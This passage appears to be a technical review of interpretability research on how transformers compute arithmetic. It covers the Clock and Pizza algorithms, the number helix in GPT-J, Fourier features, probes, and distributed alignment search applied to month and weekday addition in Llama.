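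Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. The logit of the right answer depended strongly on $a-b$ in the network with fixed attention, and much less in the ordinary one. When they cut the embeddings down to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits, against 75% for the Clock formula. With three circles, the fixed-attention network got 91.4% of answers right and the ordinary one 100%.

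A further test measured how the logits change when an embedding is nudged. Under the Pizza algorithm, nudging $a$'s embedding has the same effect as nudging $b$'s, because the network uses only their sum. Under the Clock algorithm, the two effects generally differ. Their similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. High similarity can rule out the Clock, but any algorithm that begins by adding the embeddings would also produce it, so the dependence on $a-b$ is better evidence for the Pizza.

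Across settings that partly fixed attention, the networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other, at a point that depended on the network's width. One very wide network learned the Pizza with ordinary attention. Some networks seemed to mix the two algorithms, and only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circular embeddings.

Finding numbers on a circle therefore doesn't establish that a network uses the Clock. The same caution applies to the claim that language models use the Clock, which rests partly on finding that they represent numbers on a helix.

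### Neurons as points in a numerical integral

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input to check that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the neurons do this. The paper's main network has fixed attention, 512 neurons and four frequencies.

Nearly every neuron in this network works at one frequency. Apart from a constant scale, its activation is

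$$\text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\Big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\Big)\Big],$$

where the phase $\phi_i$ is the neuron's own offset on the circle. The first cosine is the same for all neurons at that frequency. The neuron then adds an amount proportional to $\cos(wc+2\phi_i)$ to the logit of each candidate $c$. The phase in the output is twice the phase in the input, a relation that holds almost exactly across the neurons.

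No single neuron doubles the angle. A neuron responds to a broad range of midpoints and promotes a broad range of answers, so it looks like one more crude rule. But the phases cover the whole circle, and adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all phases:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\Big)\Big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The right-hand side is the Clock's score for $c$. If we measure the phase from the current midpoint, as $\theta = \phi + \frac{w(a+b)}{2}$, the ReLU depends only on $\theta$ and the second cosine becomes $\cos(2\theta - w(a+b-c))$. Integrating over the full circle then removes $\theta$ and leaves a function of $a+b-c$.

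The network can't compute the integral exactly, so it approximates the area under the curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle. Its activation and output at phase $\phi_i$ set the height, and its weights set the width. The rectangles are unevenly spaced. For one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Even so, the sum differs from the integral by only 3–5%.

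Yip and colleagues also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights, without running the network on every input. The limit was much looser, between 48% and 70%, so their explanation guarantees less than the network achieves. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched, and the approximation was accurate for 82% of the frequencies in those networks.

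The whole network's output was misleading about its mechanism. The Clock formula fitted the logits better than the Pizza formula did ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86), although the network has fixed attention. The researchers traced this to a small second component in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This component helps most when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weak, so it makes the final logits look like the Clock's. Keeping a single circle would remove this correction, which may be why Zhong and colleagues saw the Pizza pattern so clearly.

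### An illustration with ten neurons

The earlier example of ten neurons that read one circle of period 10 can be extended into an invented network small enough to check by hand. It shows why deleting neurons tells us so little about whether they share a variable. When the last digit is $d$, neuron $i$ (numbered from 0 to 9) has the activation

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(2\pi(d-i)/10)\big)$$

and writes an arrow of that length pointing at digit $i$ on an output circle. The network adds the arrows and answers with the nearest digit.

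For digit 7, neurons 5 to 9 fire at 0.31, 0.81, 1, 0.81 and 0.31, and the others don't fire. A researcher would label neuron 6, for example, with a rule for last digits from 4 to 8. The five neurons' arrows add up to an arrow of length 2.5 that points exactly at 7.

Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so an answer changes only if the sum moves by more than 18°. The effect of deleting neurons depends on which ones are missing:

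| Neurons deleted | Direction of the sum for digit 7 | Digits answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| none | exactly 7 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | exactly 7 | 10 of 10 |
| 6 | about 14° towards 8, still nearest to 7 | 10 of 10 |
| 6 and 8 | exactly 7 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 and 6 | about 24° towards 8, so the answer is 8 | 6 of 10 |

Deleting neuron 7, whose preferred digit is 7, doesn't change the direction of the sum, because the remaining arrows are symmetrical. Deleting neurons 5 and 6 makes the network fail on digits 4, 5, 6 and 7, which all make both neurons fire. Digits that make neither fire are unaffected. The damage is partial and specific to the neurons' labels, much like the damage from the Llama knockouts, yet this network uses only one angle.

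A second network could have ten neurons with the same activations and arrows, but with earlier layers that compute each activation separately and pass it along its own direction. This network would really have ten separate rules. Deleting any set of neurons would have the same effect in both networks, because the arrows of the remaining neurons would add up to the same total. Replacing the activations with the cosine formula would also work in both. These experiments can show that the neurons matter and that one formula describes their activations, but not whether the neurons read a shared variable.

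To find that out, a researcher has to change the neurons' input. In the first network, rotating the input by 36° within its plane would move all ten activations to their values for the next digit, and the answer would change accordingly. In the second network, no rotation within a single plane would do this for every digit. The researcher needs to check the activations as well as the answer, since an edit might push the network towards 8 in some other way.

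The researcher could also try to change the input to neuron 6 alone. This is easy in the second network, where neuron 6 has its own direction. In the first, all ten neurons read from the same plane and no two of their reading directions are at right angles, so a change along neuron 6's reading direction also changes the inputs to the other nine. Finally, erasing everything outside the plane would leave all the activations in the first network unchanged but alter those in the second.

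### Rival accounts of group operations

A similar ambiguity led to a disagreement over networks that multiply permutations. A permutation rearranges a list, and multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other. The 120 permutations of five items form a group, $S_5$. Numbers under modular addition also form a group, so researchers hoped to find one algorithm that worked for both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed one in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). It replaces rotations with irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$, and it is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which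 is largest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the Clock's score.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except in a simple case where the matrices are 1 and −1. They described neurons that follow discrete rules. For instance, one neuron concerns a coset, the set of permutations that send item 1 to position 5. The contributions from the two inputs cancel whenever the product belongs to the coset, so if the neuron fires, the product can't belong to it. Combining enough of these exclusions leaves only one possible answer.

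Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by altering 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, because the contributions no longer cancelled, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss almost to zero. The coset account predicts this too, since a ReLU outputs zero both when the contributions cancel exactly and when their total is negative, while an absolute value outputs zero only when they cancel. Stander and colleagues argued that the representation account doesn't predict this reduction in loss.

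Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both research teams had described the neurons correctly but incompletely. In one common representation of $S_5$, each permutation's matrix rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's input weight for a permutation is the position of one of these vectors along a fixed direction after the matrix has moved it. The weight is therefore a linear function of the matrix entries, as the representation account says. It is also the same for all permutations that send the vector to the same place, and those permutations form a coset.

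The new part of the explanation is how the neurons fit together. A complete circuit needs one neuron for every pair of vectors, or 25 neurons for this representation. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons. This explains why networks learn the first representation more often, although both use matrices of the same size.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by more than that in the idealised network, the real network must be correct on that input. The combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. It gave no guarantee for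 most of the others, many of which did not fit the explanation. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the coset account, because the choices they made in turning an informal explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account can't be true, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supports it only weakly, because a network with a different mechanism also passed.

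*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also tries to give a single description of the Clock and the Pizza, using what it calls approximate cosets. Exact cosets don't help when the modulus $p$ is prime, because the only ones are single numbers and the whole set.

Modular multiplication shows how a poor choice of basis can hide an algorithm. In earlier studies, networks trained on this task seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested that they had learned something less interpretable than the Clock. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they only seemed to use every frequency because the studies used the Fourier transform for addition. Every non-zero number modulo $p$ is a power of a fixed number $g$, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, $6 = 3^3$ and $5 = 3^5$, so their product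 is $3^8$. This equals $3^2$, or 2, because the powers of 3 repeat every six steps.

If the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of size, the network's embedding uses only a few frequencies and its neurons fall into clear groups, one for each frequency. The network was adding angles that represented exponents.

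## Testing for a low-dimensional geometry: the number helix

Many small networks that learn modular addition store numbers on circles and add their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which learned arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. They tested each model on all 10,000 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

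GPT-J did much worse in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, whose operands went up to 300 and whose prompts contained only the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the numbers small and told GPT-J to output only a number. They focus most of their detailed analysis on GPT-J because it uses plain MLPs, whose neurons are easier to interpret than those in gated MLPs.

### Periodic structure in number representations

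Two papers from 2024 had already found periodic number representations in language models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues) studied a version of GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), the model's MLPs used long periods to approximate the size of the answer, and its attention layers used short periods for modular arithmetic. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva) modelled the base-10 digits of numbers as points on a circle, but with limited causal evidence.

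Kantamneni and Tegmark first gave GPT-J 360 numbers, one at a time, and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. They then applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each period as the number grows. The spectrum had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they used 361 numbers instead of 360, so they treat the spectrum as preliminary.

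The activations also contain a linear trend. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and the position along the first of these directions rises almost linearly for the numbers from 0 to 99. It jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

These observations led to the helix formula given earlier, which has one linear term and the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The choice of 100 was partly a judgement, since other long-period components were also large. It is a natural period for a base-10 number system. The formula has nine basis functions, but only eight contribute, because the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number.

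### Fitting the helix and patching it in

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix by reducing the activations at the first operand to 100 dimensions with PCA and using linear regression to find the matrix $C$. A good fit alone wouldn't show that the model uses the helix, so they tested this with activation patching, inserting the fitted point for the correct operand instead of the real activation. The fitted point leaves out anything in the activation that the helix formula doesn't capture.

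They compared the helix with three alternatives. The PCA baseline keeps the nine directions in which the real activations vary most, the circle fit drops the helix's linear term, and the polynomial fit uses $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$. The table shows how much of the real activation's effect each replacement recovers in GPT-J. The effect is the average rise in the correct answer's logit, measured at the layer where each method worked best. The last column gives that rise for the real activation.

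| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Logit rise, real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 8.34 |
| *a* − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% | 7.45 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% | 5.48 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% | 7.86 |
| *a* modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% | 0.98 |
| solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% | 6.70 |

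For addition, the helix beats every other replacement, and most of its effect comes from the circles.

Several controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the remaining 20%, and a helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no causal effect. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix's directions from the residual stream, performance fell about as much as when they removed the whole activation. The helix at the operand is therefore close to sufficient for addition in GPT-J, and the model depends on its directions.

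### From two operands to one sum

The model still has to combine the two operands at the equals sign. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to describe the residual stream there as a sum of three helices, one each for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. At some layers, the 9-dimensional helix for $a+b$ alone worked better than a 27-dimensional PCA baseline.

They then measured each component's total and direct effects. The total effect includes everything that later layers do with the component's output, while the direct effect counts only what the component adds straight to the logits. A component with a large total effect and a small direct effect mostly supplies information to other components.

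Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of all the heads combined. Eleven of them, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the equals sign. Five late heads take the helix for $a+b$ from earlier MLPs and write it to the logits. The other four seem to handle all three helices. As a check, the researchers replaced each head's output with the helices its role allows. This preserved almost 80% of the 20 heads' combined effect.

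The MLPs matter more than the heads. Eleven of the 28 MLPs produced 95% of the effect of all 28, and the MLPs' role appears to change around layer 19. The helix for $a+b$ describes MLP outputs increasingly well from layer 14 to layer 18, and most of the effect of these MLPs is indirect, so Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they compute the sum. MLPs 19 to 27 have larger direct effects and appear to turn the sum into logits.

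At the level of single neurons, GPT-J solved 80% of the prompts with 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and all others fixed at their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the preactivation of each of these neurons, which is the number that enters the nonlinearity, as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t} c_t\,t + \sum_{t}\sum_{T} c_{Tt}\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{Tt})\Big),$$

where $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, and $T$ for the four periods. The constants $c$ and $d$ are different for each neuron. When the researchers put the fitted values into the model in place of the real ones, it kept roughly 75% of its performance. The neurons with the largest effects on the answer tended to fit best.

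As in OthelloGPT, this test is more demanding than deleting neurons. But the formula has 27 adjustable constants for each neuron, and the researchers didn't compare it with a formula of similar size made from ranges and last digits. The result therefore supports the claim that the neurons read from helices, but it doesn't show that helices describe them better than heuristics do.

In the fitted formulas, neurons in MLPs 14 to 18 depend mostly on $a$ and $b$, and neurons in later MLPs mostly on $a+b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as evidence for the Clock algorithm, but could not isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, but it could combine the angles in another way, as the Pizza networks do.

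### How the periods separate rival answers

A simplified score shows why a model might want several periods. Suppose each of the four circles votes for a candidate answer according to its angular distance from the true sum. A candidate that is off by $d$ then gets

$$S(d) = \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} \cos\frac{2\pi d}{T}.$$

| Candidate is off by | *T* = 2 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 | Total |
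|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short periods clearly separate the right answer from one that is off by 1, while the period of 100 barely does. The short periods can't separate it from an answer that is off by 10, because the two have the same last digit. Only the period of 100 does, and by just 0.19. None of the four periods can separate the right answer from one that is off by 100, so the model needs something else for that, such as the linear term. A period of 200 would also work, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that period in the answers that some late neurons promote.

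The real model doesn't weight the periods equally, but its mistakes follow the pattern this example predicts. Among GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too small and 27.9% were 10 too large. The researchers first suspected a failure to carry. That would make answers that are 10 too small more common when the last digits of the operands add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference. The most common dominant period in the final logits was 10. The logits also showed a general preference for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers were more often too small than too large.

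These errors don't favour the helix over heuristic neurons. If a model had reliable rules for the last digit and less precise rules for the range, its most common mistakes would also be off by 10.

The linear term alone could not explain GPT-J's accuracy at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Adding positions along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the problems with sums below 100, while GPT-J solved more than 80% of them. Circles can greatly enlarge the small differences between neighbouring numbers.

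When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, Bolton and colleagues found that the wrong digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B were at chance, possibly because they got most of the products wrong. Qwen's errors are what we would expect if it tracked period 2 more reliably than period 10. But Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers, and neurons with rules for odd and even numbers could produce the same errors.

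### Tasks and models where the helix explains less

In the table of patching results, the helix is less successful outside addition and subtraction. It does worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and, narrowly, the simple equation. On integer division it does no better than the polynomial. The activations on these tasks contain information about numbers that the helix does not capture, although the helix still has a causal effect on every task.

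All these tasks except addition have only one variable operand, so they test how the model represents $a$ but not how it combines two changing numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons for all four arithmetic operations with two variable operands, so their claim covers more of arithmetic than the Clock does.

The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B. The helix works well for its operands, but the helix for $a+b$ has a smaller causal effect at the equals sign than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional or modified algorithms, perhaps because of its gated MLPs. They also point out that the Llama3-8B neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe have patterns they didn't see in GPT-J. The two teams' most detailed evidence therefore comes from different models, and the case for an angle-adding algorithm is weakest in the Llama family,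 where the heuristic neurons are best documented.

### Fourier peaks without usable digits

Periodic number representations are common in language models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from three families and found that their number embeddings (the vectors for number tokens before the first layer) had the same 63 strongest frequencies. A classifier built from sine waves could also identify numbers from the models' later layers, usually with over 90% accuracy, even when the numbers appeared in ordinary text.

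But a peak in the spectrum is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including word embeddings that predate large language models. They found the same peaks in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, even though such a list has no representation of last digits for a model to use.

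They then tested whether a linear classifier could recover a number's remainder from its embedding, using models with about 300 million parameters that they had trained on the same text. They scored the classifier with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. For the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, scored no better than chance, even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

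The reason is that the Fourier transform measures differences between averages. The peak at period 10 depends on how far apart the average embeddings for the ten last digits are, while a classifier also needs the individual numbers within each group to stay close together. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can't beat guessing without some power at the relevant period or its harmonics, and that no amount of power guarantees success. Their proof uses embeddings of the form

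$$e(n) = Ar + Bm,$$

where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ counts the complete periods below $n$. For period 10 these are the last digit and the number of tens.

For the numbers from 0 to 99 with $A = 1$, setting $B = 0.01$ puts 7, 17 and 27 at 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02, so the last digit is easy to read. Setting $B = 1$ puts 8, 17 and 26 all at 8, and even the best classifier would correctly identify the last digit of only 19 of the 100 numbers. But the average positions for consecutive last digits are still one unit apart, so the power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases.

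Fu and colleagues altered the transformer's training text to see what makes the digits readable. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the usual frequencies, the peaks remained but the classifier performed at chance. Swapping numbers between passages, which broke the link between numbers and the surrounding words, lowered the score for the last digit from 85 to 29. The architecture also mattered, since adding residual connections to the LSTM made its digits readable.

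Training on addition doesn't always produce these circles either. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three, and the models developed clear features for periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted in a single token, the representations varied with the random seed and the training method, and the classifiers stayed near chance. Models can apparently learn sums that use one token per number without forming the decimal circles. The circles in GPT-J may therefore come more from ordinary text than from practice at short sums.

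None of this overturns the patching results. Fu and colleagues found that remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read almost perfectly in pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and Kantamneni and Tegmark showed directly that changing the helix changes the answer. The spectrum alone would not have established either finding.

### Reading a quantity without finding its use

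A linear probe can also read a model's inputs from its activations without being able to read the result. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* and trained linear probes on its activations at the point where the answer begins. The probes identified the last digit of the first operand with 87.0% accuracy and that of the second with 98.1%. Their accuracy for the last digit of the sum was 12.7%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

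The model nevertheless got 94% of additions right at the lengths it had trained on, so it could produce digits that the probe couldn't find. It might store the sum in a form that a linear probe misses. Tokenization could also explain part of the failure. The probes used operands up to 999, so about half of the sums had four digits. Llama needs more than one token to write those, so it can start the answer before it has computed the last digit.

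Training the same model with extra numerical supervision raised the probe's accuracy for the sum to 84.8%. The model still got only 27% of additions right when the operands were one or two digits longer than in training, and 0.1% when they were three or four digits longer. Making the last digit easier to read therefore did not give the model a procedure that works for numbers of every length. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers may also be harder to represent, so the addition step may not be what fails.

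Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested both whether quantities could be read from a model and whether the model used them, in the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. They examined 108 quantities at the equals sign, such as operands, digits and carries, to see whether a probe could find each one and what shape its values formed. They had listed related quantities for 46 of the 108. When one of those 46 had a clear shape, they also tested whether the shape remained after they removed the related quantities, and whether deleting the shape changed the answer.

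The third test is needed because arithmetic quantities depend on one another. In 23 × 17, the product of the last digits is 21, so the answer must end in 1. A circle that seems to represent the answer's last digit might therefore come entirely from a representation of the smaller product. When Kumar and colleagues removed such related quantities, only 19% of the shapes still counted as belonging to the quantity they seemed to represent. Those shapes affected the answer about as often as the others did (41% versus 42%).

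Only 46 of 1,330 combinations of model, layer, quantity and preprocessing passed all four tests. That number depends on strict thresholds, and a model can still use a representation that fails the third test. In the study's comparison, a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a product of two circles, also did better than a plain helix. But the plain helix had a single period, so the result isn't evidence against a helix with four periods.

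Removing the directions that one of these shapes occupied lowered addition accuracy by an average of 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia-6.9B and 2.0 in Llama3.1-8B. This fits the earlier finding that the helix for $a+b$ matters less in Llama, though Llama might also store the same information in several places. Kumar and colleagues deleted or replaced the shapes without moving activations along them, so they didn't test whether any of the models adds angles.

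### The helix as input to heuristic neurons

The helix at the operands is compatible with the bag of heuristics, because heuristic neurons need information about the numbers and a helix could supply it.

An invented neuron shows how one of their rules could arise. Suppose the neuron reads two parts of the helix for the sum $s$, the circle with period 100 and the linear direction, and fires when

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-162)}{100} + 0.01(s-162) > 0.6.$$

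For two numbers up to 99, this neuron fires exactly when their sum lies between 150 and 180. The cosine also peaks at 62, but there the linear term cancels it. Nikankin and colleagues would label this neuron with a range, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its preactivation with one cosine and one linear term. Both descriptions would be right, and the range's sharp edges would come from the nonlinearity.

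The helix for the sum is also compatible with heuristics. If many neurons respond to ranges and last digits of $a+b$ and write to the residual stream, their combined output will vary with $a+b$ both periodically and gradually. A helix could fit that output well even if the neurons had learned their rules separately. Finding a helix after the MLPs have run therefore doesn't show how they computed the sum.

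The two accounts do disagree about whether a single procedure organises the neurons. In GPT-J, earlier MLPs read the operands and later ones read the sum. This is some evidence for a single procedure, because we would expect it if the model computed the sum as an intermediate step. A bag of heuristics in which every neuron contributes directly to the answer wouldn't need that step. But Nikankin and colleagues also describe indirect heuristics, which supply information to later layers, so their account allows for some order.

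The studies also cover different ranges of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept their operands below 100 so that every answer would fit in a single token in all three models. They fitted the helix only to those numbers, and the jump at 100 suggests that GPT-J represents larger ones differently. Nikankin and colleagues used operands from 0 to 300, two thirds of which have three digits, so the fitted helix doesn't apply directly to most of them.

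Some of the reported rules would be difficult to derive from this helix even for small numbers. A neuron's preactivation is a linear function of the residual stream, and no linear combination of the helix's terms has a period of 3 or 16. Yet the list of heuristics includes remainders after division by 3, and the Llama3-8B neuron labelled "divisible by 8" mostly promotes multiples of 16. In the small transformers that Fu and colleagues trained, remainders for 3, 7 and 9 could barely be read from the embeddings. To follow such rules, neurons would need other periods in the residual stream or would have to build the pattern from the outputs of earlier neurons.

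## Tracing the geometry back to individual neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for two operands into a helix for their sum. Feucht and colleagues looked for it in Llama-3.1-8B, where the evidence for the helix was weaker, and traced much of the step to 28 neurons in one layer. They could describe these neurons both individually and as parts of a few circles.

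They started from questions about dates and times, such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. This is less direct than moving six steps around a circle, as a model that places the months on one might do. Llama gets the 14 with the same neurons it uses for "6+8=".

### Searching for a variable in any direction

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model holds the month, the offset and the answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced this method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher first writes down an algorithm with named variables, then searches for a subspace of the activations that behaves like one of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

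The search is a form of activation patching that isn't tied to neurons or any other fixed axes. The researcher runs the model on an original prompt $o$ and a counterfactual prompt $c$, then replaces only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o).$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Training adjusts $R$, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the patched model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. For example, patching the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

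A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the choice of axes matters. It outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1, and its hidden layer simply rotates the inputs by 20°:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. To test whether $h_1$ stores the first input, we run the network on (0, 1) and replace $h_1$ with its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60. If $h_1$ stores the first input, both inputs now count as 1 and the network should answer "true". But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers "false". If we undo the rotation before the swap, the network answers "true", so the first test failed only because it used the wrong axes. This hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so its neurons are not a privileged basis, and the example doesn't show that neurons are equally misleading in an ordinary MLP.

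Geiger and colleagues also found that a successful search can make a variable look simpler than it is. In a language model that judged whether one word entails another, they found a subspace that behaved perfectly like a single true-or-false variable but, on closer inspection, contained separate representations of the two words.

### August becomes 8

Feucht and colleagues ran the search separately for months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. In all four tasks, the important change happened in the layer 18 MLP at the last token. The table gives the interchange accuracy just before and just after that MLP. For plain addition, the starting value and the offset are the two operands.

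| Task | Starting value, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, accuracy for swapping the starting month falls by about 80 points, which suggests that the MLP has begun to merge the month with the offset. In plain addition, the search separates the operands poorly even before the MLP.

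These subspaces have between 8 and 16 dimensions, but a small number of dimensions doesn't always imply a simple geometry. Any seven points fit in six dimensions, so an eight-dimensional subspace could hold the seven weekdays in any arrangement. The result for addition is much stronger, because 16 dimensions hold 199 different sums. The search could also have overfitted on weekdays. It adjusted more than 30,000 numbers using pairs drawn from only about 70 correctly answered prompts, so the test pairs reused prompts from training.

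Patching between tasks is a better test, because the search never trained on such pairs. Feucht and colleagues took the answer from "6+8=" and inserted it into questions about months, using the subspaces for both tasks together. If the model represents the unconverted sum at this point, it should answer February. At layer 18, the patch worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. The success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar and clock tasks.

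They also patched in the other direction, from month questions into plain sums. Inserting the answer from "six months after August" made the model output 14, and the patch never made a month more likely. Two questions with the same answer could produce different numbers, such as 3 and 15 for March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a position in the year.

This patch produced the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds when it reasons about months, because the sums are always small. The circles described earlier would produce the same error, because numbers that are 100 apart fall at the same point on each circle.

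The intermediate sum also helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when it had to count past December. For questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching into a plain sum still revealed the correct total (30) 63% of the time. The model often adds correctly but then fails to convert the total into a month. If it moved around a circle instead, December would be no harder to pass than any other month.

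### The circle of weekdays

Llama does have circles for days and months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse-dictionary features with similar directions. They called a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift could split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The weekday circle nearly met this definition. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" for adding days and months.

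Feucht and colleagues dispute that conclusion for Llama-3.1-8B. They found the circle throughout the layers at the token that names the day or month. At the last token, where the model combines this information with the offset, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, even though the answer subspace already worked after layer 18. The circle therefore seems to describe how the model represents days before and after the calculation, but not how it adds.

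The results of Engels and colleagues don't necessarily conflict with this. An intervention that changes Tuesday to Friday on the circle should change the answer even if a later layer converts Friday to a number before adding.

More recent work suggests that the weekday circle behaves like seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at a constant speed and measured the effect on later layers. The model's behaviour changed little near each weekday and rapidly between them.

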